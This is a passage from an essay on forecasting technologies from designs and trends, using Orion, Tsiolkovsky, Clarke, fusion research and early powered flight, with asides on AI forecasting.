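Mistakes about the ship would change Dyson's forecast less than mistakes about economic growth. His tables include only the cost of the fuel. If the whole ship cost ten times as much, the voyage would come 59 years later at 4 per cent growth. Halving the growth rate to 2 per cent would delay it by 173 years. The American economy has grown by less than 3 per cent a year on average since 1968, which pushes the date past 2200.

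Only C, one of the three quantities in the formula, comes from the design. The growth rate is an extrapolated trend, and A is a guess, based on one expensive rocket programme, about what people will think worth paying for. Dyson admitted that he could not say who would go or why.

He later gave up on the ship too. In his 2012 foreword, he estimated that a bomb-driven starship would reach at most about 2,000 miles per second, a third of his optimistic figure, and would take 400 years to get to the nearest star. He preferred light sails, which a giant laser at home would push to perhaps half the speed of light. A sail launched much later would overtake the bomb ship. Interstellar voyages may still begin around the time he predicted, but on his later view they will not use the ship whose cost he used to calculate that date.

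### Two designs that flew

Exploratory engineering means using known physics to work out what a machine could do when nobody can yet build it. Dyson's starships are an example. No one can check them against a finished machine, but two older examples can be checked this way.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian pioneer of space travel, wrote *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) before anyone had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket. He related the speed that a rocket gains to the speed of its exhaust:

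speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for air resistance and gravity. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres per second, roughly what burning hydrogen in oxygen provides, the starting mass has to be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times the final mass. Propellant therefore makes up 7.5 of every 8.5 tons at launch, which is difficult but plausible. With an exhaust speed of 2 kilometres per second, the ratio rises to e^(9.4/2), or about 110, leaving less than 1 per cent of the starting mass for tanks, engines and cargo. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid hydrogen and oxygen could get a rocket to orbit but gunpowder could not.

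Tsiolkovsky was right that rockets could reach space, though he had nothing like a blueprint. His equation does not explain how to pump liquid hydrogen or keep an engine from burning through. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, but a reader in 1903 could not have used the equation to tell whether it would take ten years or a hundred.

Arthur C. Clarke did the same for communications satellites. In *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (1945), he pointed out that a satellite 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth takes exactly a day to orbit, so one above the equator would stay over the same spot. Three such stations could relay radio and television to the whole planet. He calculated that one station could broadcast to half the globe with about 1.2 kilowatts, less than half of what the London television service used to reach places within fifty miles. He also used Tsiolkovsky's equation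 to show that rockets built in stages could reach that orbit.

The first commercial satellite of this kind, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, and by 2021 the orbit held more than 500 working satellites, according to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications*. Clarke was right about the orbit and the relay scheme but wrong about some details. He expected people to live on the stations, and he suggested powering the transmitters with a steam engine heated by sunlight, though he mentioned that photoelectric devices might do better.

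Clarke's dates are more revealing, because they changed within the year. His letter of February 1945, *Peacetime Uses for V2*, described the same three stations and placed them "perhaps half a century ahead", or about 1995. In October, after the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, he wrote that atomic power had brought space travel half a century nearer and that atomic rockets were probably less than twenty years off. He added that the local television networks then being planned might be in use for only 20 or 30 years, which implies relay stations by about 1965 to 1975.

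Within eight months, his date moved by 20 to 30 years while the design stayed the same. The second date was much more accurate, but his reason for it was wrong. Atomic rockets did not arrive, and a chemical rocket launched Early Bird.

### The case for more exploratory engineering

Both men appear in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, a July 2026 essay by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The essay responds to forecasts that, within a year or two of taking over AI research, AI will produce molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that fly at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI objects that the forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will be but very little about how difficult the inventions are. It proposes that some researchers choose one technology, define it exactly, state what the AI can do and how much of it is available, and then estimate how long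 the work would take or what it would need.

If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion cleverer ones presumably could too. A calculation about the weaker systems therefore gives a limit that also holds for the stronger ones, so the method does not require a theory of superintelligence.

Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky and Clarke in response to the complaint that such work never succeeds. It then admits that it chose these examples to illustrate its point, and that the record might look "far less rosy" if anyone could see all the failed attempts. This is a serious weakness. People remember Tsiolkovsky and Clarke because rockets and satellites flew. A fair list would include proposals regardless of their outcome. Clarke's article alone would supply a success, the relay stations, and a failure, the atomic rocket within twenty years.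 Orion would also be on the list, but nobody could say whether it was a success or a failure.

Epoch AI also says the aim is more to show a plausible route to a technology, given enough resources, than to predict when it will exist. The two examples support that aim, but not the last step of Epoch AI's procedure when that step asks how long the work will take. Taylor answered that question with a far more detailed design than Tsiolkovsky's or Clarke's, but his estimate of a finished ship in five or six years for $500 million remains untested.

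The design gave the Orion team a strong case that the ship could fly and a good idea of its payload and speed. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke made both kinds of forecast, feasibility and performance, with much less than a blueprint. To forecast a date, the team would have had to list every step between the drawings and a flight to Saturn. Its list covered the engineering, but the steps that stopped the project were getting money from the Defense Department or NASA and getting permission to explode bombs in the open air. Orion's history doesn't show whether a design would yield good dates once somebody agreed to pay, but fusion power, whose dates have slipped through decades of public funding, gives some reason for doubt.

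## Fusion power: late despite known physics and detailed designs

Nobody funded Orion, so its forecast dates could not be tested. The American government has funded fusion research since 1951, and its officials have forecast the results for most of that time. Both sides of the blueprint debate cite this record. The forum writer who expected human-level AI to take longer than commercial fusion treated fusion as a technology that already has its blueprint. Others answer that nobody has ever had a workable design for a fusion power station, so its lateness is what we should expect if forecasting requires a blueprint.

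Each side is right about a different part of the project. Physicists understand the reactions, and engineers have complete drawings for the largest experiments, but nobody has a proven design for a plant that could sell electricity at a competitive price.

### What a fusion machine has to achieve

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus combine to make a helium nucleus, which carries off a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries off the rest. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which requires fuel hotter than about 50 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, and it would cool at once if it touched a wall.

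Magnetic confinement uses a magnetic field to hold a plasma far thinner than air for seconds at a time. The most successful device for this is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists developed. Laser fusion, also called inertial confinement, uses a pellet of fuel smaller than a pea. Lasers heat the pellet's surface, either directly or through X-rays. The surface blows off, and the recoil crushes the rest of the pellet. The fuel burns for about a ten-billionth of a second before it flies apart.

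The British engineer J. D. Lawson worked out in 1955 what either kind of machine would have to achieve. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, go through the reasoning. The neutrons escape, so only the helium nuclei heat the plasma. For the plasma to keep itself hot, they must supply heat at least as fast as it leaks away. Leaving out the energy lost as radiation, this means

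n²⟨σv⟩ε / 4 ≥ 3nT / τ

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature, ε is the energy of one helium nucleus, and ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature. The confinement time, τ, is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. Rearranging gives

nTτ ≥ 12T² / (⟨σv⟩ε)

The left side is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. Between roughly 100 and 250 million degrees, ⟨σv⟩ rises about as fast as T², so the right side stays close to 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Physicists give the temperature here in thousands of electronvolts (keV), each equivalent to about 11.6 million degrees.

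A machine can also run with some heating from outside. Its gain, Q, is the fusion energy it produces divided by the energy used to heat the fuel, and Q = 1 is scientific breakeven. By the same simplified calculation, the triple product a machine needs is proportional to 1 / (1/5 + 1/Q). A gain of 10 therefore requires four times the triple product of breakeven, and ignition, where the plasma heats itself entirely, requires six times. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical power station would need a gain of about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers. The laser figure is higher because lasers waste much of the electricity they use.

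Lawson did not consider how to confine the plasma. Like Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, his result is exploratory engineering because it sets a requirement that applies to any design. It also gave fusion researchers an agreed measure of progress, which Donovan finds missing from superintelligence.

### Where the blueprint stops

The Sun and the hydrogen bomb show that fusion releases energy, and the bomb shows that people can cause it, but neither shows that anyone can build a fusion power plant that runs cheaply for thirty years.

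Wurzel and Hsu list what a power station needs beyond a high triple product. The wall around the plasma has to survive years of neutron bombardment. The plant has to make its own tritium, which is scarce in nature because half of any stock decays in 12.3 years. Workers have to be able to inspect and repair the machine, and a regulator has to license it. In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for the American Congress, Rowberg (2000) expected these engineering problems to be about as hard as the physics. Even while calling for faster development, Dean and colleagues conceded that the nuclear technology for a reactor "must be developed substantially".

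Developers also disagree on the type of machine. Tokamaks and laser targets have come closest to net energy, but Wurzel and Hsu report that most private fusion companies have chosen other approaches with poorer results so far, because they expect them to be cheaper or easier to sell. Those who say that fusion power stations lack a blueprint are therefore right, and the late arrival of fusion electricity is not evidence that blueprints fail to make forecasts accurate. Fusion experiments are a better test, because engineers designed them in detail and officials predicted when they would work.

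### Five dates for five budgets

In July 1976 the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration, the agency in charge of American fusion research, published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The plan offered Congress five schedules, called Logics, with a choice of dates for a demonstration reactor, a first power station from which companies could develop commercial ones.

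| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost, billions of 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary steady level | Perhaps never | – |
| II | Growing slowly, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III | Ample within limits | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Money only a secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V | Every reasonable request met at once | About 1990 | 20.1 |

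Logic II costs more than Logic III because laboratories need money every year, and it has more years to pay for.

The planners also allowed for surprises in the physics. Under Logic III, good results in a review due in 1979 would bring a tokamak power station forward to 1995, and disappointing ones would put it back to 2005. Uncertainty about the physics could therefore shift the date by about ten years, while the choice of budget could move it from 1990 to never. The planners listed 21 things they still had to learn or develop, from the behaviour of burning fuel to plant maintenance, and did not claim to have a finished design.

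Congress funded something close to Logic I. Rowberg lists the amounts Congress approved each year, and the last column below converts them to 1978 dollars using Rowberg's inflation adjustment.

| Budget year | Logic II, $ millions | Logic III, $ millions | Actual, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 273 |
| 1988 | 572 | 879 | 190 |
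| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |

From 1978 to 1998 the total was about $4.5 billion, or 29 per cent of what Logic III required. Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee that drew up the plan, describes how this happened in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004). In October 1980 President Carter signed an act calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant by about 2000. But the energy crisis was ending, President Reagan took office three months later, and nobody carried out the act.

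The plan made conditional predictions of the kind Popper accepted. The passing of 1998 did not refute the prediction for Logic III, because its funding condition was not met. The planners also wrote that at the pace of Logic I, which is what happened, a practical system "might never be built". But to forecast when fusion power would arrive, a reader of the plan had to guess how much funding Congress would provide.

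Officials still kept giving single dates. According to Rowberg's history, the Atomic Energy Commission expected a demonstration power reactor in the mid-1990s, then, by 1974, no earlier than the late 1990s. In 1976, with slower funding, the date became 2005 to 2010. By the mid-1980s the Department of Energy said practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. In 1990 it adopted a target of 2025. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a presidential panel reported in 1995 that a demonstration reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040 were reasonable goals if the money came. By 2000 the Department of Energy had no target date.

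### When Congress did pay

Fusion researchers often blame the delays on lack of money, and the table strongly supports them. Dean thought that the Compact Ignition Tokamak, an American ignition machine proposed in the 1980s, would probably have succeeded by 2004 if anyone had built it. Only claims about machines that were built can be checked, which rules out Dean's claim and Taylor's date for Orion.

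In 1975 Congress authorised $215 million for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, expecting it to give "the first major demonstration of scientific breakeven". The 1976 plan had it starting in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982. Its best result, in May 1994, was 9.3 megawatts of fusion power from 34 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.28. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England reached a gain of 0.63 in 1997, which is still the record for a tokamak. Dean describes the big machines of that generation as having reached conditions "approximating" breakeven, though the Princeton reactor's gain was well below the 1.0 that breakeven requires.

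GAO, Congress's auditor, warned in *Fusion* in 1979 that research was at too early a stage to assume that all the problems had been found. This is the argument from missing blueprints, because N, the number of steps remaining, was unknown. GAO also complained that the Energy Department's budget documents were optimistic about fusion without making clear that nobody knew whether it could ever be commercial.

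### A curve that flattened

A forecaster who distrusted official plans could have ignored them and followed the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, updated their earlier collection of published results. These are some of the tokamaks in it:

| Year | Machine | Triple product, keV·s/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
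| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET, England | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2021 | JET | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 20 months on average. Thirty years after the 1995 Princeton result, no tokamak had beaten it. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, should reach about nine times that result, a level a tokamak would have reached by about 2001 at the old average rate.

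Growth in the record was already slowing during the period the average covers. The record rose more than a thousandfold in the nine years to 1978, then fivefold in six years, fivefold again in seven, and by less than a third in the last four. Anyone who looked at the recent points instead of the whole trend could have seen the slowdown, but not that the record would stay flat for three decades.

Wurzel and Hsu find the same pattern in other types of fusion machine, with rapid early gains that slow down near breakeven. They give the usual explanation, which is cost. Small machines produced the early gains, but later steps each needed a much larger machine, and ITER's cost has passed $25 billion. A forecast that extends the curve by date therefore holds only if someone keeps paying for the next machine. In 2021 and 2023, JET's operators ran longer pulses to prepare for ITER rather than trying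 for the record, and instead set records for total energy, at 59 and then 69 million joules.

The triple product is also an imperfect guide to gain, which is what people want. The Princeton shot with the record triple product had a gain of only 0.16, because the plasma was about twice as hot as it needed to be. JET's record gain came from a shot with a lower triple product. Wurzel and Hsu warn that designers can trade density against confinement time, but cannot use either to make up for the wrong temperature.

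### ITER's drawings and its power law

ITER ought to satisfy anyone who wants a blueprint. Design work began after Reagan and Gorbachev met in 1985, and the result specifies the machine down to its bolts. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. Its dates have moved as follows:

| Schedule of | First operation | Deuterium-tritium fuel |
|---|---|---|
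| 2006 | 2016 | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

In both 2006 and 2024, ITER was expected to start in ten years. Before that, the partners had planned to decide on construction in 1998, but they had not yet chosen a site when Dean spoke in September 2004. The later delays had ordinary causes for a huge project: late parts from several continents, faulty welding surfaces on sections of the vacuum vessel, the pandemic, and a change in the material of the inner wall. None of them required new physics. Managers could see from the drawings which steps remained but not how long each would take, and no one had built anything like ITER before.

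The drawings also do not show that the plasma will behave. Most of the heat in a tokamak leaks out through turbulence, and when physicists settled ITER's design they could not calculate the leak reliably from basic laws. They fitted a power law to measurements from earlier tokamaks instead. The standard version, from 1998, is

τ = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × P^−0.69 × n^0.41 × M^0.19 × R^1.97 × a^0.58 × k^0.78

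Here I is the electric current in the plasma in millions of amps, B the magnetic field in teslas, P the heating power in megawatts, n the density in units of 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre, M the average mass of the fuel nuclei, and R the radius of the ring in metres. The last two terms describe the plasma's shape, where a is its thickness relative to the ring and k is how far it is stretched vertically. Doubling the radius while holding the other terms fixed makes the confinement time almost four times as long. Doubling the heating power instead cuts it by more than a third, because a more strongly heated plasma leaks faster.

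With ITER's values (15, 5.3, 87, 10.1, 2.5, 6.2, 0.32 and 1.7, in that order), the formula gives about 3.6 seconds, close to the 3.7 that Wurzel and Hsu list. JET reached 0.8 seconds in one of its best shots of 1991, so ITER's designers are extrapolating by a factor of four or five. They have good reason to trust the fit because it covers machines of very different sizes. But nobody can derive the exponents from theory, just as AI developers can't derive theirs, and a plasma heated mainly by the helium it produces may lose heat differently.

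Fusion researchers used this kind of reasoning from early on. The 1976 plan listed "Scaling" first among its 21 items and scheduled tests of how confinement changed with a machine's size, current, density and temperature. Fusion and AI therefore differ less sharply than the forum writer supposed. In both fields, people decide to build a larger and more expensive system because a fitted curve indicates that it will perform better. Fusion researchers still depend on the curve, although they know much more about why performance improves and have a formula for how much is enough.

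### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in Livermore, California, finished its laser in 2009 at a cost of $3.5 billion and did not need to wait for a bigger machine. Its builders had a complete target design and simulation codes from decades of nuclear weapons research. In 2004, Dean said the aim was to achieve ignition around 2010.

In the laboratory's usual design, 192 laser beams enter a small metal cylinder and heat its inner walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays strike a fuel capsule in the middle and drive its shell inward at hundreds of kilometres per second. A small region at the centre, the hot spot, should ignite first and then ignite the colder, denser fuel around it.

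Simulations of the original design predicted a yield of roughly 10 to 20 million joules, but when the ignition campaign ended in September 2012, its best shots had released only a few thousand joules. The shortfall in pressure was much smaller, with the hot spot reaching between a third and a half of the pressure it needed. Fusion heats the fuel, which causes more fusion, so a design that falls moderately short on pressure can miss its predicted energy by a factor of thousands.

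The codes used the right physical laws but did not capture some of what happened in the real target. A dense shell pushing on lighter material is unstable, like a layer of water resting on oil, and small bumps grow into spikes that carry cold matter into the hot spot. Wurzel and Hsu describe the standard correction for this as the ratio of the measured yield to the yield of a perfectly smooth implosion. The ratio was one tenth for several shots in 2007 and 2009 at OMEGA, a smaller laser in Rochester, New York. At Livermore, the bumps came partly from the thin plastic membrane that held the capsule in place and the tube that filled it with fuel. The X-rays also pushed more weakly and less evenly than the codes had predicted.

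The team learned from experiments what to change. In 2013 they changed the start of the laser pulse to compress the fuel less but keep the shell more stable, and the yield rose to 14,000 joules and then 17,000. Later they replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, narrowed the filling tubes and enlarged the capsules. In December 2022, with a thicker shell and about 8 per cent more laser energy than in the previous year, they passed breakeven.

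| Date | Laser energy, MJ | Fusion energy, MJ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 1.7 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

By April 2025 the yield was close to what the original simulations had predicted. The feasibility forecast was right, but breakeven came about twelve years after the date Dean had given.

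The triple product had tracked progress toward the ignition threshold for years, but it did not indicate how much the yield would jump in August 2021. It was 1.7 × 10²² in the August 2017 shot and 1.6 × 10²² in the August 2021 shot, while the yield rose about 25-fold. Wurzel and Hsu explain that once the hot spot ignites, its temperature rises sharply and the fuel blows apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time. They stop using the triple product for the laboratory's shots from that point on.

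The laboratory had a blueprint in 2009, since competent people expected its design to ignite within about three years. They were wrong about how well their codes described a real capsule, and they could not have learned this from the drawings. The forecast also made little allowance for steps nobody had yet thought of, such as finding a better way to hold a capsule. GAO's 1979 warning covered magnetic fusion as well as lasers, and it still applied after the laser was finished.

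### Correcting the simulations with experiments

Researchers have since found ways to account for past errors in their forecasts. In *transfer learning*, they train a neural network on a task with plentiful data, then adjust it to a related task with little data. *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2018) applied this technique to shots at OMEGA. Researchers trained a network on a large set of simulations that took little compute, then retrained part of it on a small number of real shots. *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021) extended the idea of combining simulation and experimental data to the National Ignition Facility.

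In 2025 Brian Spears and colleagues at Livermore published a forecast of this type in *Science* that they had made before the December 2022 shot. They combined simulations with results from earlier shots to estimate how much real implosions vary, and computed a more than 70 per cent probability of ignition. A single simulation of a perfect capsule would not have shown this variation. When the team had tried to repeat the August 2021 result, the best attempts gave only about half its yield, partly because no two capsules have the same flaws.

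One success cannot show that the method is well calibrated, since a forecaster who gives 70 per cent should be wrong three times in ten. The forecast was also much easier than the one in 2009, because it concerned the next shot, a small change from a design that had already reached a gain of 0.69. But by 2022 the Livermore team, like the house builder, had the plans and also a record of earlier jobs, which the 2009 forecast lacked.

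### What remains before a power station

The gain of 4.1 is relative to the energy in the laser light alone. The laser draws about 300 million joules from the grid for each shot, about 35 times the energy the record shot released. A power station would also have to fire several times a second, but the laboratory fires at most a few fusion shots a week.

SPARC, which the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, has the nearest projected date of any tokamak. Its stronger magnets should let it pass breakeven despite being much smaller than ITER. Wurzel and Hsu's first paper listed SPARC for 2025 and ITER for 2035, and their August 2025 update gave 2027 and 2039. Over the roughly four years between the two papers, the expected wait for SPARC fell by two years, while the wait for ITER did not shrink. Commonwealth announced in 2024 that it would open a power station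 in Virginia in the early 2030s, and another company, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

Wurzel and Hsu give two reasons why companies might move faster than governments have. The companies aim for cheaper machines, so each step costs less, and they can use more than 65 years of existing physics and computer codes. These are good reasons to expect quicker experiments, but weaker reasons to expect quicker progress on reactor walls, tritium and maintenance, where there is little experience to draw on.

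In *Five technological achievements! (That we won't see any time soon.)*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Muir (2025) predicts that there will be no commercial fusion power by 2050, but would not be shocked by a continuous fusion reaction within ten years. Muir's prediction fails if, in 2050, a commercial reactor is producing electricity at no more than three times the cost of the most expensive of coal, gas, wind, solar and hydroelectric power. This forecast needs supporting evidence as much as Helion's does.

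In Logic III of the 1976 plan, the nearest equivalent to ITER, a prototype power reactor or ignition test machine, starts in 1985. The demonstration reactor follows 13 years later, in 1998, with another experimental reactor in between. If ITER starts burning deuterium and tritium in 2039 and the same interval follows, a demonstration reactor would open in 2052. That estimate uses an "aggressive" schedule and assumes no further delays, although there have been delays so far. It does not apply to a company that skips ITER. If SPARC works on time, the same 13-year interval would lead to a demonstration reactor in 2040.

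Muir's other reason is economic. Renewable sources already supply about 30 per cent of the world's electricity, and Muir doubts that there will be much incentive to commercialise fusion if renewables can meet most of the demand. As with Orion, engineers could solve every technical problem and customers could still choose an alternative.

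## Powered flight: forecasts made before anyone could control an aircraft

Fusion laboratories had detailed designs and still missed their dates. In 1900 nobody had a working design for a powered aeroplane, and several well-informed people thought it would take much longer to arrive than it did. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew one on 17 December 1903.

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but only for small fliers. Sceptics pointed out that even the condor weighs much less than a man. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, showed that wings could carry a man by making about 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896. He also published measurements of the lift of curved wings. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, flew an unpiloted steam-driven model, nearly 14 feet across, for more than half a mile. Petrol engines were also becoming more powerful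 for their weight.

Nobody knew how a pilot could keep a flying machine balanced. Lilienthal steered by swinging his body, and died in 1896 after a gust upset his glider. Octave Chanute, an American engineer, wanted a mechanism that would shift the wings automatically while the operator sat still. In *Chanute Experiments* he insisted on testing full-sized machines with a rider, because models seldom fly the same way twice and "cannot relate the vicissitudes which they have encountered".

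### Newcomb, the *New York Times* and Wilbur Wright

Langley was the optimist. He wrote in *McClure's Magazine* that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened", but gave no date. The article is reprinted in Library of America's *Into the Blue* (2013).

In September 1901 the same magazine published the best-argued case against him, *Is the Airship Coming?* by Simon Newcomb, who was among the most eminent American astronomers. Newcomb argued that if an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect", and that carrying a man would take a new metal or a new force. He did not mention Langley's model, which had already flown.

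His geometry is correct, but a designer can get round it. The lift of a wing is

L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the wing's area, V its speed through the air, C a number that depends on its shape and angle, and k a constant for air. Doubling the load on each square foot therefore requires flying √2 times as fast, or 41 per cent faster. If the larger machine is otherwise as efficient, the power it needs rises with weight times speed, by a factor of 8 × 1.41, or about 11. An engine eight times as heavy can supply that if it gives 41 per cent more power per pound. Newcomb had found a requirement for engines, which were improving, and had presented it as a barrier.

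Newcomb also assumed a particular design, and it was the wrong one, which shows that a claim that something is impossible can depend on a blueprint too. His design needed a metal that could form a sheet 20 metres square and one millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size would come close on weight, at about 1.1 tonnes, but it would flop. The Wrights needed no such metal, because they stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced one wing above another with struts and wires, as in a bridge.

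Newcomb returned to the subject in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903. According to *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the article, he repeated the argument from size. He also asked how a flyer would ever land, since "once he stops he falls a dead mass" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). The Wrights, whom he did not consult, had solved this problem about a year earlier. In the autumn of 1902, they landed hundreds of times by gliding down to the sand and skidding to a halt.

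Newcomb died in 1909. Two years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* asked what he would have said about a young man who had flown from St Louis to New York in a machine that involved no new force or material. Newcomb was still right when he wrote that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad inference.

The *New York Times* published its editorial "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly" on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac River. According to the passage in EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), the writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to fly easily, and one with no wings ten thousand. The writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might manage it in "from one million to ten million years". The editorial, also quoted in News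 Talk 1130's *The Arrogant Prediction* (2022), added that even this depended on better materials. The Wrights made their first powered flight 69 days after the editorial appeared.

The editorial was partly a joke, but its writer did use a method, which was to take a made-up rate of evolution and assume that engineers would be a thousand times slower. Engineers can see why a wing failed and change it the same week, so if anything the writer should have assumed they would be faster.

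Wilbur Wright's forecast is more interesting because he knew more about the problem than almost anyone. At a banquet in Paris in November 1908, he said that in 1901 he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, and that he had avoided predictions ever since. The brothers made their first powered flight 28 months after that conversation. Wilbur was recalling private remarks from seven years before, so the exact figure of fifty years deserves little weight, but he had reason to be discouraged in 1901. That summer the brothers' new glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes turned the wrong way when they tried to bank it.

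### Langley's engine and the Wrights' glider

Langley would have won the race to powered flight if power had been the only obstacle. He contracted Stephen Balzer to build what Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly* calls the world's first "aero engine". Balzer's version produced 8 horsepower and ran for only a few minutes at a time. Langley's assistant, Charles Manly, rebuilt it to produce 52 horsepower for up to ten hours. Google Arts & Culture says the rebuilt engine had the best power-to-weight ratio of any engine in the world until 1906.

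The Wrights' engine was crude by comparison. *1903 Engine* describes a cast aluminium body with an ordinary gaslight tap as the fuel valve and without a proper carburettor. The engine produced nearly 16 horsepower when it started, but dropped to 12 as it warmed up.

| | Langley's Aerodrome | Wright Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 52 hp | 12 hp |
| Engine weight per horsepower | 2.4 lb | 15 lb |
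| Weight of machine with pilot | about 750 lb | about 750 lb |
| Result in 1903 | Crashed at launch, 7 October and 8 December | Four flights on 17 December, the longest 59 seconds |

The two machines weighed about the same, but the one with over four times the power failed. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces the National Air and Space Museum's account, attributes the failure to Langley's decision simply to enlarge his successful models, whose aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a machine of that size. Newcomb's warning about scale applied to this machine, but it concerned only one way of designing aeroplanes.

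The Wrights began with gliders, working on control before adding a motor. "It is possible to fly without motors, but not without knowledge and skill," Wilbur wrote (quoted in Schools Wikipedia's *Wright brothers*, 2007). To bank, the pilot twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. A movable surface in front raised or lowered the nose, and from 1902 a movable rudder stopped the machine from swinging the wrong way in a turn.

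After the bad summer of 1901, the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 model wings. They found that the accepted value of k in the lift equation, 0.005 in the units of the time, was far too high. Their own value was about 0.0033, which by itself cuts the predicted lift by a third. The tunnel tests also gave them more efficient wing shapes. They then treated a propeller as a wing moving in a circle and used the same data to design two large, slow propellers that wasted little of the engine's power.

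In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, whom the Wrights were fighting in court over their patent, tried to show that Langley's Aerodrome could have flown first. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* lists some of his changes, including solid laminated ribs in place of flimsy hollow ones, reshaped propellers and a new carburettor. The old engine now produced only about 35 horsepower, two-thirds of its original power. The modified machine managed hops of less than five seconds. These hops are poor evidence for Langley's design, but they do suggest that a strong engine can get a bad aeroplane briefly into the air.

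### Whether the engine curve could have dated the flight

A little algebra shows how far power can make up for poor design. Let c be the total weight that a design can keep up per horsepower, w the engine's weight per horsepower, and F the weight of everything except the engine. The machine can fly when cP is at least F + wP, so the power it needs is

P = F / (c − w)

The Flyer weighed about 570 pounds with its pilot but without its engine, and it flew with about 62 pounds per horsepower. The other rows below assume worse designs of the same weight.

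| Weight the design keeps up per horsepower | Power needed with the Wrights' engine | Power needed with Langley's engine |
|---|---|---|
| 62 lb (the Flyer) | 12 hp | 10 hp |
| 25 lb | 57 hp | 25 hp |
| 12 lb | Cannot fly at any power | 59 hp |

These figures overstate the advantage of the large engines, which would also need stronger frames and bigger wings. Even so, they show that the minimum engine performance needed for flight depended on the aircraft's aerodynamics. The Wrights' aerodynamics were good enough to fly with a mediocre engine, but someone with a better engine could have flown a less efficient design.

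A forecaster in the 1890s who followed the engine curve would therefore have got a range of dates. The range started no later than 1894, when Hiram Maxim ran a four-ton machine with 360 horsepower of steam along a track in England. It lifted off its rails and was wrecked. Maxim had enough power but no tested way of controlling the machine in free flight, and nine more years passed before anyone flew. At the late end, Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in November 1906 with an engine of about 50 horsepower and much worse control than the Wrights had. Without the Wrights, somebody would probably have flown within a few years of 1903. The curve could support a forecast of "within a decade or two", far better than Newcomb's or the *Times*'s, but not a forecast of the exact year.

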